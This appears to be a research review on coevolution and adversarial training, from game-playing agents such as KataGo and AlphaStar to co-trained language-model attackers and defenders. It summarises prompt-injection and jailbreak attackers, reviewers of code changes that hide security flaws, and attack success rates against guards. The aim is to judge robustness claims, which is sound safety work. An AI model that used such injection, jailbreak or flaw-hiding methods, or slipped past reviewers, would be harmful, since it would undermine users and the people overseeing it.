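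De Jong tried the algorithm on a game with hidden numerical abilities, like the numbers games. Rounding hid small improvements, and mutations lowered ability more often than they raised it. Averaged over 50 runs, the learners' weakest ability kept rising when the search used an archive and fell when the same search ran without one. The test archive grew throughout. De Jong also proved that a version keeping only a fixed number of layers of learners, along with the tests that separate them, can lose ground no matter how many layers it keeps.

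De Jong later designed MaxSolve for developers who want the highest average score, and found it more efficient than the Pareto archive for a range of settings on one test problem. MaxSolve's guarantee probably covers only the tests found so far, which would reconcile it with Ficici's proof that a run can move away from the best average strategy even if it forgets nothing. Suppose ten tests exist, of which agent P passes six and agent Q passes four. P leads by two passes to one after the run has found two tests, but Q leads by three to two after it has found four. A search that correctly favors the agent with the higher average on known tests then switches from P to Q, even though Q is worse across all ten.

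*A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (Ficici and Pollack, 2003) proposed an archive for the Nash equilibrium, called Nash memory. One part holds the current mixture of strategies, and the other keeps further strategies in reserve. In rock-paper-scissors, a search that has found only rock plays rock. When it finds paper, it switches to paper and puts rock in reserve. When it finds scissors, it still has all three moves, so it computes the equilibrium and plays each a third of the time. If the reserve were too small to keep rock, the search would switch to pure scissors, and rediscovering rock would restart the cycle. The guarantee therefore requires an unlimited reserve. Nash memory originally covered only symmetric games. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games in which players have different roles, such as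 predator and prey.

As with a hall of fame, none of these guarantees covers an opponent that the search has not found.

### How copies distort a rating

Ratings have a further problem, which arises even when the pool contains every possible strategy. Rock, paper and scissors tie if each plays all three, itself included. Now put a second copy of scissors in the pool:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Scissors (copy) | Average |
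|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rock now looks like the best move and paper the worst, although the game has not changed. Elo ratings shift in the same way. Neighbouring checkpoints are often near-copies, so a developer who saves checkpoints more often in one phase of training can change the ranking without meaning to.

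Elo also fails without copies if the results form a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found such a cycle among three real Go programs: two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network and one a policy network, and an older program called Zen. They compared the actual results with the predictions of Elo and of their own extension, which gives each player two extra numbers to represent cyclic strengths:

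| Match | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The extended version gets all three right, partly because it has three adjustable numbers per player instead of one, so it can fit the same results more closely.

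To remove the effect of copies, Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging. Imagine two people who each pick an agent from the pool, at random if they like, and then let the two agents play. The method finds the equilibrium of this picking game and scores every agent by its average result against the equilibrium mixture. If several equilibria exist, it takes the most even one. In the pool with two copies of scissors, the equilibrium picks rock and paper a third of the time each and each copy of scissors a sixth of the time. Rock's score is then

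$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1) = 0$$

and the others also score zero. Extra copies only divide the same third into smaller pieces.

The method works for agents and tasks too. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published results for 20 players on 54 Atari games, the human player tied with the best programs of the time. They concluded that the usual averages had favoured the programs because too many of the games suited them.

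Nash averaging has drawbacks, some of which Balduzzi and colleagues point out. A small change in the results can change the scores abruptly. In one of their examples with three agents, a tiny change moves one agent from a three-way tie to a score of −1.5. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the equilibrium may rest on only a few tasks even when plenty of data exist, and that users can't give important tasks more weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging is a rediscovery and generalisation of an older idea called maximal lotteries. Attempts to extend Nash averaging beyond two-player, zero-sum games can lose the protection against copies, and the paper proposes a rating meant to keep that protection in general.

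Every rating depends on what is in the pool, which is the more serious limit for an overseer. If the pool contained only rock and scissors, Nash averaging would rank rock first.

### Exploitability

Exploitability doesn't depend on a pool, because it measures how a strategy would do against the opponent best suited to beat it. Let $u(\sigma, \tau)$ be the expected payoff of strategy $\sigma$ against strategy $\tau$ in a zero-sum game, and let $v$ be the value of the game, which is the payoff that the best possible strategy can guarantee. Then

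$$E(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. A player who always chooses rock gets −1 against paper, so its exploitability is $0 - (-1) = 1$, the highest possible. A player who chooses each move a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent, so its exploitability is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time, and each of the other two moves a quarter of the time, averages $-\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} = -\tfrac{1}{4}$ against paper, so its exploitability is 0.25. In the predator example the value is 60%, so the sprinter has an exploitability of 50 percentage points and the all-rounder has none.

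In a game like Go, nobody can check every $\tau$. An overseer can train one attacker, $\hat\tau$, and measure how well it does. The attacker can't do better than the best response, so

$$v - u(\sigma, \hat\tau) \le E(\sigma)$$

The test therefore gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, because a failed attack may mean only that the attacker didn't learn enough. For example, an attacker that has discovered rock and scissors but not paper gains nothing against always-rock, so the test finds no weakness, even though no strategy in the game is more exploitable.

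Opponents that haven't been trained to expose a weakness can miss it almost completely. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, analyse a game with a series of challenges. The responding player wins by answering every remaining challenge correctly, and a wrong answer passes that role to the opponent. A random opponent answers each challenge correctly half the time. If an otherwise perfect agent makes a mistake with 20 challenges left, it loses to a random opponent only if that opponent gets all 20 right, which happens about once in a million games. A skilled opponent would win every time. Benford and Lehre prove that an evolutionary algorithm that tests players only against random opponents almost certainly needs exponential time to find perfect play. With coevolving opponents, the number of games needed grows, with high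 probability, only slightly faster than the square of the number of challenges.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The best-known test of this kind involves KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It gets stronger with more search steps per move, called visits, and becomes superhuman at about 64 visits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports a 97.3% win rate when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

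*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes the training method. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches, it predicts each reply by running KataGo's own network, whereas ordinary self-play programs assume the opponent chooses moves the way they do. The attacker can run the network on any position but has no access to the network's weights.

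The attacker beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then capturing the whole ring. This works because KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring. The attacker plays Go so poorly overall that amateurs beat it easily. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help, and it also works against other superhuman programs.

KataGo, an amateur and the attacker therefore form a cycle in which KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. In a pool of just these three, all would tie under Nash averaging. That result is right if an enemy can choose the opponent, but absurd as a measure of who understands Go. Averaging results over a large conventional pool would instead hide KataGo's weakness, because losses to one opponent barely change an average.

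Such a defeat therefore shows a gap in an agent's capability, but it is poor evidence that the agent lacks capability. The gap matters to an overseer who wants to know whether the agent is reliable against people who look for gaps.

### How the defences fared

The trick is easy to explain, so a strong program should be able to learn to avoid it. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions based on the attack to the training games, and the resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues tested two of these networks and tried two further defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network type caused the weakness.

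They then trained new attackers against each program. All of those in the table used some version of the ring:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates are below the original 97%, so the defences helped. The defences also made some attacks fail when the program searched more. But human players find the different rings about equally easy to handle, while the programs had to learn each variation almost from scratch.

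The training also left other weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from an early checkpoint of the original attacker to give it more freedom to explore. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing, and a seemingly dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

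The nine-round experiment also shows that a cross-play matrix can mislead. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers could beat the earlier versions of KataGo. Against past opponents, this looked like a healthy arms race with no forgetting. Tseng and colleagues then used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the final version to train a new attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions. It beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits.

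### What a failed attack proves

That fresh attacker did much worse when KataGo searched more, winning only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. The low score reflected the limits of that one attacker, since the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of its games against the same version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. An auditor who had tested only the fresh attacker might have concluded that this final version was nearly safe at 4,096 visits.

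Something similar happened earlier in the experiment. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, which made those versions look safer than the ones just before and after them. The ninth attacker then beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

A report that "no attack succeeded" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also describes how hard the attackers tried. An overseer would want to know how much computing the attackers used, whether they could query the agent freely, how much search the agent had, and how many starting points the developer tried. The starting point mattered in Go, because the attack with the two stones came from an attacker that began from an early checkpoint. Failed attacks by several varied and well-resourced attackers are some evidence of safety,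 but they cannot establish an upper bound on exploitability.

Searching for attacks can also take a lot of computing. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent plays badly without training an attacker. It might find more mistakes with the same amount of computing, though a mistake would matter less if no opponent could bring about the position.

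### The position in 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether today's versions of KataGo have the same weakness. Two reports from 2026 are relevant, but neither settles the question.

In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing dumb. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, Ke described messy, senseless-looking moves that people had learned from weak programs built to attack strong ones, and said the method can work even after giving the program a head start of nine stones. The method sounds much like the attacks from 2022, and Ke's comments suggest that a top player thinks the weakness still exists. However, the evidence is only Ke's remark, and the report gives no win rates.

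A month earlier, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo by two games to one, as 강 reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). In at least the first two games, Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. In the second game, Shin protected the head start by choosing an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, and won by four and a half points. That is good ordinary Go, so we can learn something from the win about the size of KataGo's lead over the best human, but almost nothing about how exploitable KataGo is.

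### AlphaStar's exploiters

Developers used purpose-built opponents in training before anyone attacked KataGo. AlphaStar, which reached the top human tier in StarCraft II in 2019, trained in what DeepMind called a league. Benford and Lehre count this method as a form of competitive coevolution.

The league's main agents were meant to become strong all-round players. They trained against each other and against saved copies of past players. DeepMind also trained two kinds of exploiter. Main exploiters played against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. League exploiters looked for strategies that the whole league handled badly. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general, so it could specialise in a single unusual attack. DeepMind kept copies of the exploiters in the league as opponents, so the main agents had to learn to defend against them. It also regularly reset the exploiters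 to a starting network that had learned from human games, so that they would look for new attacks.

The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go used the same basic idea with less variety. Each attacker continued from the one before, and all of them used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues consider methods that maintain a population of strategies, such as AlphaStar's, promising for Go, but they did not test any. Even if such a league removed the ring attack, an overseer would still need to train an attacker outside it, because the final agent would have trained against the league's own exploiters.

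## What have measurements of co-trained language models shown?

Developers also train language models against each other, with one model attacking and another defending. Most of the attacks are prompt injections or jailbreaks. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to give help it should refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate (the share of attacks that work), which is a relative score like a predator's catch rate.

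### Three measurements from GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker that looks for prompt injections. OpenAI trained it against a range of defending models, with about as much compute as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. In each exercise, the attacker receives a goal and one place to write, such as a file or search result. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and it gets no reward if that version breaks the rules.

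To study how the two sides develop, OpenAI ran smaller experiments in which an attacker trained alongside a small GPT-5 model. It took three measurements:

- **Attack success during training** rose and dipped repeatedly. OpenAI interprets the dips as moments when the defender learned to resist the current attacks, after which the attacker found new ones.
- **The defender's robustness**, measured as the share of held-out attacks it resisted, climbed roughly steadily.
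- **Saved attackers against saved defenders**, as in a cross-play matrix, gave a consistent order. Later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones, whichever defender they faced.

The first measurement fits OpenAI's interpretation, but also fits a cycle in which the attacker returns to an old kind of attack whenever the defender has forgotten it. The other two measurements are more informative because each keeps one side fixed. The held-out attacks did not change, so the defender must have improved at resisting them. In the matches between checkpoints, early and late attackers faced the same defenders. If the attackers had been cycling, some later attackers should have done clearly worse than earlier ones against at least some defenders.

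The held-out attacks are less independent than the term implies. The robustness score averages six benchmarks, five of which consist of attacks by OpenAI's own trained attackers. Only the sixth uses outside attacks, which come from people playing an online game. If a defender's score rose from 20% to 90% on the five related benchmarks and stayed at 20% on the outside one, the average would still rise from 20% to 78%.

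### How OpenAI kept the attacker from narrowing

OpenAI also trained defenders against attackers that never learned. The defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. In the reverse experiment, an attacker trained against a defender that never learned became better at beating that defender but did worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on one kind of attack. OpenAI describes this second comparison but doesn't publish its numbers. If the description is right, an overseer who scored each attacker only against its own training partner could have picked the narrower one.

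In early experiments with a single learning defender, attackers often settled on a small class of attacks, so OpenAI added more defenders with different strengths. To check whether variety helped, it trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks that worked on each defender against the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

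This is encouraging for the training method, but if the best attacks are specific to one model, a fixed set of attacks written against older models will underestimate how vulnerable a new one is.

### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a production model. The company ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each broad type of task and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works on software by itself. These tests are harder than a random split, which would put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets.

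| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks, held-out datasets and coding tasks | Resisted over 50% on every set, and 89% on the best | Attacks in each set |
| New attacks by GPT-Red, in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Under 4% succeeded | Attempts |
| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | 0% succeeded, after OpenAI rejected one apparent success as a grading error | Attacks in the dataset |
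| One hard category of direct attack | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | Attacks in that category |

OpenAI does not state in its text how many attacks these percentages represent, and it defines attack success in two ways. In an earlier experiment, it counted a task as broken if any of the attacker's tries worked, while the figure of under 4% is an average over attempts. The difference matters a lot when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

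In the first row, a rate just above 50% would mean that nearly half the attacks in the hardest set still worked. Some of those successes may be grading errors, since OpenAI warns that noise in its tests can keep any model from reaching 100%. The tests also left out the safeguards that surround a deployed model, so real attackers would probably succeed less often than these figures suggest.

OpenAI reports no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the results depend on luck in one run. Only one experiment comes with a range. In it, GPT-Red and an ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 each made three separate attempts at ten data-theft tasks, and GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. The range shows how much the attacks varied between attempts, but not how much they would vary between training runs, because the same trained GPT-Red made all three of its attempts.

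The more important omission is a test against a new attacker trained to beat GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adjust its text to GPT-5.6 within an exercise, which makes it a better test than a stored list of attacks. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and the human attackers had written theirs for older models. KataGo usually beat the earlier attackers from its own nine rounds of training, but it lost most of its games to a new attacker when it used a moderate amount of search. The published results don't show whether GPT-5.6 would do better against a new attacker.

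The evidence that GPT-Red itself became capable is stronger. Attacking GPT-5.1 in the competition's scenarios, it succeeded more often than the human attackers had. OpenAI also tested it against an AI agent, built by another company, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red achieved all three goals OpenAI set. It had first practised on a simulation of the agent, but the agent was not part of its training.

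### A level score in code review

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peer Pressure* that the defender's training reward keeps rising if the attacker stops improving. They therefore judge progress using an attacker from a separate run, opponents from earlier in the same run, and experiments that freeze one side.

Their attackers make changes to real software that complete a task while hiding a known type of security flaw. Reviewers then decide whether each change is safe. There are four attackers and four reviewers, all of them small trainable additions to the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model. To settle who is right, a program runs each change in an isolated copy of the software and checks whether the flaw can really be exploited. The attacker's reward is

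$$R = F\,(1 - q)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the change works and contains the intended flaw, and 0 otherwise. The value $q$ is the reviewers' average confidence in the correct answer. If four reviewers give the correct answer confidences of 0.35, 0.28, 0.44 and 0.21, then $q = 0.32$ and the attacker earns 0.68. If the reviewers later improve so that $q$ rises to 0.68 for the same change, the attacker earns only 0.32. Its reward has halved although its work is exactly as good as before.

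The training method compares two attackers only when both have faced the same task and the same reviewers. Each attacker's score is its reward minus the other's, so the difficulty of the task and the strength of the reviewers cancel out. This raised the final reviewer's accuracy on unfamiliar software by 2.3 percentage points compared with using an average over mixed tasks.

Over 1,000 rounds, the attackers evaded the current reviewers 14% of the time on average, with no significant trend. Against the reviewers from the start of training, their evasion rate rose from 19% to 37%. The reviewers' balanced accuracy against the starting attackers rose from 62% to 89%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on flawed and clean changes, so guessing scores 50%. These results show the Red Queen effect in a language-model experiment. An overseer who saw only the 14% average would have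 missed large gains on both sides.

Pahwa and colleagues also give the rise from 19% to 37% as the result of a control in which only the attackers learned, which leaves the source of these figures unclear. Their cross-play matrix, with 120 valid attacks per cell, supports the claim that the co-trained attackers improved as well. Attackers evaded reviewers from earlier in the run 38% of the time on average, reviewers from the same stage 14%, and later reviewers 5%.

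Pahwa and colleagues then looked for signs that some attackers were especially good against particular reviewers. They modelled each cell as an overall average plus one number for the attacker's strength and one for the reviewer's. What remained varied six times as much as chance alone would produce. This could mean specialisation, but they point out that it could also arise because rates can't fall below zero. For example, average evasion rises from 5% against later reviewers to 14% against current ones and 38% against earlier ones. These steps are 9 and 24 percentage points, but on the Elo scale they are about 200 and 230 points, which is nearly the same difference in skill.

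They also avoid counting pairs of checkpoints in which each does better against some opponents, because with this much noise, chance alone would produce that result in about 14 out of 15 pairs. Anyone who applies Pareto dominance to a matrix of win rates could mistake such noise for real differences. More games per cell would help, but every match requires language-model calls, as Raj and Deb (2026) warn in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, which recommends such matrices for attackers and defenders.

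### Smaller gains further from training

The reviewers' gains shrink as the tests become less like the training:

| Test of the reviewer | Before co-training | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by the starting attackers | 62% | 89% |
| 100 held-out cases from the training application | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| 400 cases from four unfamiliar applications | 59.3% | 64.8% |

The last row averages twelve training runs, and the training curves average three. The gain of 5.5 points on unfamiliar software is real but modest. A simple program that only counted surface features, such as how many safety checks a change added or removed, scored 57.9% on the same kind of test. The reviewer scored higher, but some of its accuracy may come from similar shortcuts.

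Pahwa and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter version of the reviewer on seven applications and tested it on 172 known flaws from a public benchmark. It found 23, compared with 10 after ordinary security training and 7 with no extra training. It found one of the 31 hardest flaws. Because the benchmark flaws came from real projects and not from the training attackers, the result is good evidence that some of the skill transferred, though the reviewer still missed most of the flaws.

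The test against an attacker from a separate run does not show whether co-training improved the reviewer. The final reviewer scored 62.3%, which is better than guessing, but Pahwa and colleagues did not test the pre-co-training reviewer on the same cases. They acknowledge that the figure can't be compared with that earlier reviewer's 59.3% on a different set. The attacker also came from the same training method, so its attacks may resemble those the reviewer saw during co-training.

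Freezing one side shows more clearly whether the opponent has to adapt. A reviewer trained against frozen attackers reached 60.8% on the unfamiliar applications, so about 1.5 points of the 5.5-point gain came without an adapting opponent and about 4 points came with one.

Pahwa and colleagues repeated the method with jailbreaks, training attackers against guards that decide whether to block a request. They tested both sides against partners from earlier in the run. The cells show how often attacks based on 320 held-out requests got past the guard and drew a harmful answer:

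| | Partner at 25% of training | Partner at 50% | Final partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final attacker | 38.2% | 31.5% | 9.3% |
| Final guard | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

The final attacker and the final guard each perform best against the oldest version of the other, so neither seems to have lost the ability to handle earlier opponents. The attacker also improved from 12.4% to 27.8% against WildGuard, a published guard that had no part in the training. Since WildGuard did not change, this is the best evidence in the study that an attacker's gains extend beyond the guards it trained against.

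The final guard also reduced attack success on a public test of 1,725 items, from 36.0% with no guard to 4.6%. About half of the items are harmless requests, which can't count as successful attacks. Among the harmful requests alone, attack success fell from 72.0% to 9.2%.

### What Self-RedTeam and ACEA hold fixed

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, Self-RedTeam, which uses a single model for both roles. The model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers it as the defender, without access to the reasoning it produced in the other role. The model learns in both roles, while the starting requests and the judge that scores the answers stay fixed.

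Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reached a Nash equilibrium, the defender would answer every prompt safely, at least according to the judge. The proof relies on a refusal scoring zero and an unsafe answer scoring below zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would gain by using it and the defender would gain by refusing, so the two would not be in equilibrium. Real training, though, may stop far from equilibrium.

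They compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. During training, the model that faced fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless, and it scored higher than the self-play model on refusing when it should. On most outside tests, the order reversed. The table gives the attack success rates for a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
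|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Someone who chose between the two methods by their training scores would probably have picked the weaker defender. But self-play's advantage is largest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting requests for training, and there is no advantage on DAN.

Liu and colleagues also used three automated attack methods from other researchers, each of which adapts to the model it faces. Self-play reduced one method's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model from 21.8% to 10.8%, and another's from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third method, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam trained only on single exchanges, so this test lies outside the game that the proof covers. A low success rate for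 one kind of attack may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another.

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) holds much more fixed. An attacker and a defence compete over a target model, and no model is retrained. The participants can adapt only by using written hints from earlier rounds. The experiments used one attacker, four defences and four targets, with 30 rounds for each pairing tested. This design can't show what training does, but it can separate causes that a single success rate combines.

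For example, one deliberately weak defence got a perfect score in a 30-round run without blocking anything, because the target model refused every request by itself. When the target was the most permissive model, attacks got past the same kind of defence in 21 of 30 rounds. To measure attacks separately from defences, the arena also generates and scores the target's answer to a blocked attack, without delivering it.

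Some of GPT-5.6's improvement may also have causes other than training against GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 scored 95.9% on one category of attack, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 is an older model that differs in many other ways. OpenAI does not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

Shen and colleagues ran one pairing three times and got success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If every round had the same independent 13.3% chance of success, the average of those rates, there would be only about a 4% chance that at least one of the three runs had no successes. The differences between runs therefore probably weren't due only to chance in individual rounds. The attacker may have learned different things from its early attempts. A training run has many more opportunities to diverge in this way, so the lack of repeated runs for GPT-Red matters more.

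### Real escalation or familiar tests?

These experiments could be examples of healthy escalation, in which both sides keep learning skills that work against other opponents. The tests may instead resemble the training so closely that they mostly measure how well each side has adapted to its training partners.

The evidence against simple cycling is fairly strong. In tests covering several stages of training, later agents usually did better against fixed opponents, both in the GPT-Red experiments and in the two parts of *Peer Pressure*. Familiarity also can't explain every gain, because some of them involved opponents or tasks from outside the run. These were the improvement against WildGuard, the extra flaws found in real projects, and the lower success of other researchers' attack methods.

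However, those outside gains are much smaller than the gains within training, at least for defenders. The code reviewers gained 27 points against their starting opponents and 5.5 points on unfamiliar software. Much of what they learned was probably specific to the application and opponents they trained with. A similar difference could go unnoticed in OpenAI's results, because most of its robustness tests use attacks from its own trained models.

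I would therefore put more weight on the evidence about attackers than on the evidence about defenders.

A successful attack on an outside system shows that the attacker is capable of it, but a defender that resists every attack in a test might still fail against a better attacker. An overseer can reasonably conclude that GPT-Red and the attackers in *Peer Pressure* became more capable, even where their success rates in training dipped or stayed level, but would need more evidence to conclude that the defenders became robust to attackers in general.

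A direct test would freeze copies of the defender from early in a run and from the end, then train several new attackers against each with the same amount of computing. If the new attackers did much worse against the later copy, its robustness would extend to attackers it had not trained against. If they did about equally well against both, most of the apparent progress would have come from familiarity with the attackers used in training. Neither OpenAI nor Pahwa and colleagues report such a test.

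## What can an overseer watch while training is still running?

After every update, an overseer can check the rewards, game records, agents' text and saved weights that the training program already produces. This takes almost no extra computing, whereas training several new attackers against an early and a late copy of a defender takes too much to repeat every day. The checks mostly show that something has changed. Finding out whether the agents have improved usually requires extra matches or training.

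### Maps of genetic change

Cliff and Miller proposed two measures that take little compute. They applied them to pursuers and evaders whose controllers they encoded as bit strings. An elite bitmap shows the bit string of each generation's best individual as a row of black and white squares, with later generations below earlier ones. A bit that stays the same for many generations appears as a vertical stripe.

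An ancestral Hamming map compares each of these strings with those of the best individuals from earlier generations. It shades each cell by the Hamming distance between two strings, which is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110 and 11100 are 2 apart. A long period with little genetic change appears as a block of small distances, and a takeover by a distant relative appears as a sharp edge. If a population returned to an old genotype, its string would be close to an old one and further from those in between.

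Neither map requires a match, but neither can distinguish improvement from mere change. The predator robots in the 47-centimetre arena had 256 bits. If each bit has a 2% chance of flipping per generation and selection has no effect, the expected distance from an ancestor after $t$ generations is

$$D(t) = 128\,\bigl(1 - 0.96^{\,t}\bigr)$$

This gives a difference of 43 bits after ten generations and 126 after 100, while two random strings differ by 128 on average. The lineage would keep changing without learning anything. A map can also fail to show a cycle, because a population may rediscover an old strategy encoded in different bits.

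### Distances between neural networks

The obvious counterpart for a neural network is the distance between its weights at two checkpoints. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, compared this with the distance between the networks' outputs. For networks $f$ and $g$ and a sample of $N$ inputs, the squared output distance is approximately

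$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |f(x_i) - g(x_i)|^2$$

In one experiment, an image classifier was trained from three random starting points. The three sets of weights moved steadily apart, while the outputs at first followed nearly the same path. In another experiment, the network's weights and outputs both kept changing after its test error had levelled off. Output distance is therefore a better measure of change in behaviour than weight distance, but it is no better at showing improvement. It also takes little computation, since a few hundred inputs were usually enough to estimate it to within a few per cent.

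A language model's output is a probability distribution over possible texts, so researchers usually compare two models by KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

An overseer can track the KL divergence between the current model and the original, which is zero if both give every text the same probability. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested how well this and other measures of change predict the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. In a small image experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in weights explained 34% to 58% and changes in internal activations explained 52% to 55%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Both papers studied training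 on fixed tasks, so it is unclear how well KL divergence would predict forgetting when a model trains against an opponent that is also learning.

A developer could build the equivalent of an ancestral Hamming map by running every checkpoint on the same few hundred prompts and calculating the divergence between each pair's outputs. If a model cycled through rock, paper and scissors, its fourth checkpoint would match its first even if their weights differed. The prompts would need to include situations from actual matches, or the map could miss the behaviour that was cycling.

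An evolved program's source code can be used to roughly predict its ability. Kumar and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicted a Core War program's generality from a numerical representation of its code. The model explained 46% of the variation among programs it had not been fitted to. Measuring generality properly takes battles against 317 human-written programs. The prediction isn't accurate enough to replace those battles, but it could help a developer decide which programs to test first.

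### Warnings from games already played

Match results can give a warning even when rewards look healthy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on a negotiation game. Its reward and the length of its games rose, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model fell. Meanwhile, nearly all of its self-play games began to end in the same way. They measured this with match entropy:

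$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{o} p_o \log p_o$$

where $p_o$ is the share of games that end in a win, a draw or a loss. $H$ is 1 if the three are equally common, 0.63 if wins and losses split evenly with no draws, and 0 if every game has the same result.

To detect a stall, they combine $H$ with two running averages of the reward, a fast one $b_{\text{fast}}$ that follows recent games and a slow one $b_{\text{slow}}$ that changes gradually:

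$$\lambda = \bigl(1 - \tanh|b_{\text{fast}} - b_{\text{slow}}|\bigr)\sqrt{1 - H}$$

A value of $\lambda$ near 1 is meant to indicate that learning has stalled. The first factor probably has little effect, since it is still 0.90 when the two averages differ by 0.1 on a reward scale from −1 to 1. $\lambda$ therefore depends mostly on the entropy $H$, and a low $H$ can have more than one cause. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, which gives $\lambda = 1$, the same value as for two negotiators stuck in a bad habit. The evidence that the negotiators were playing badly came from the fixed Gemini opponent, not from the entropy.

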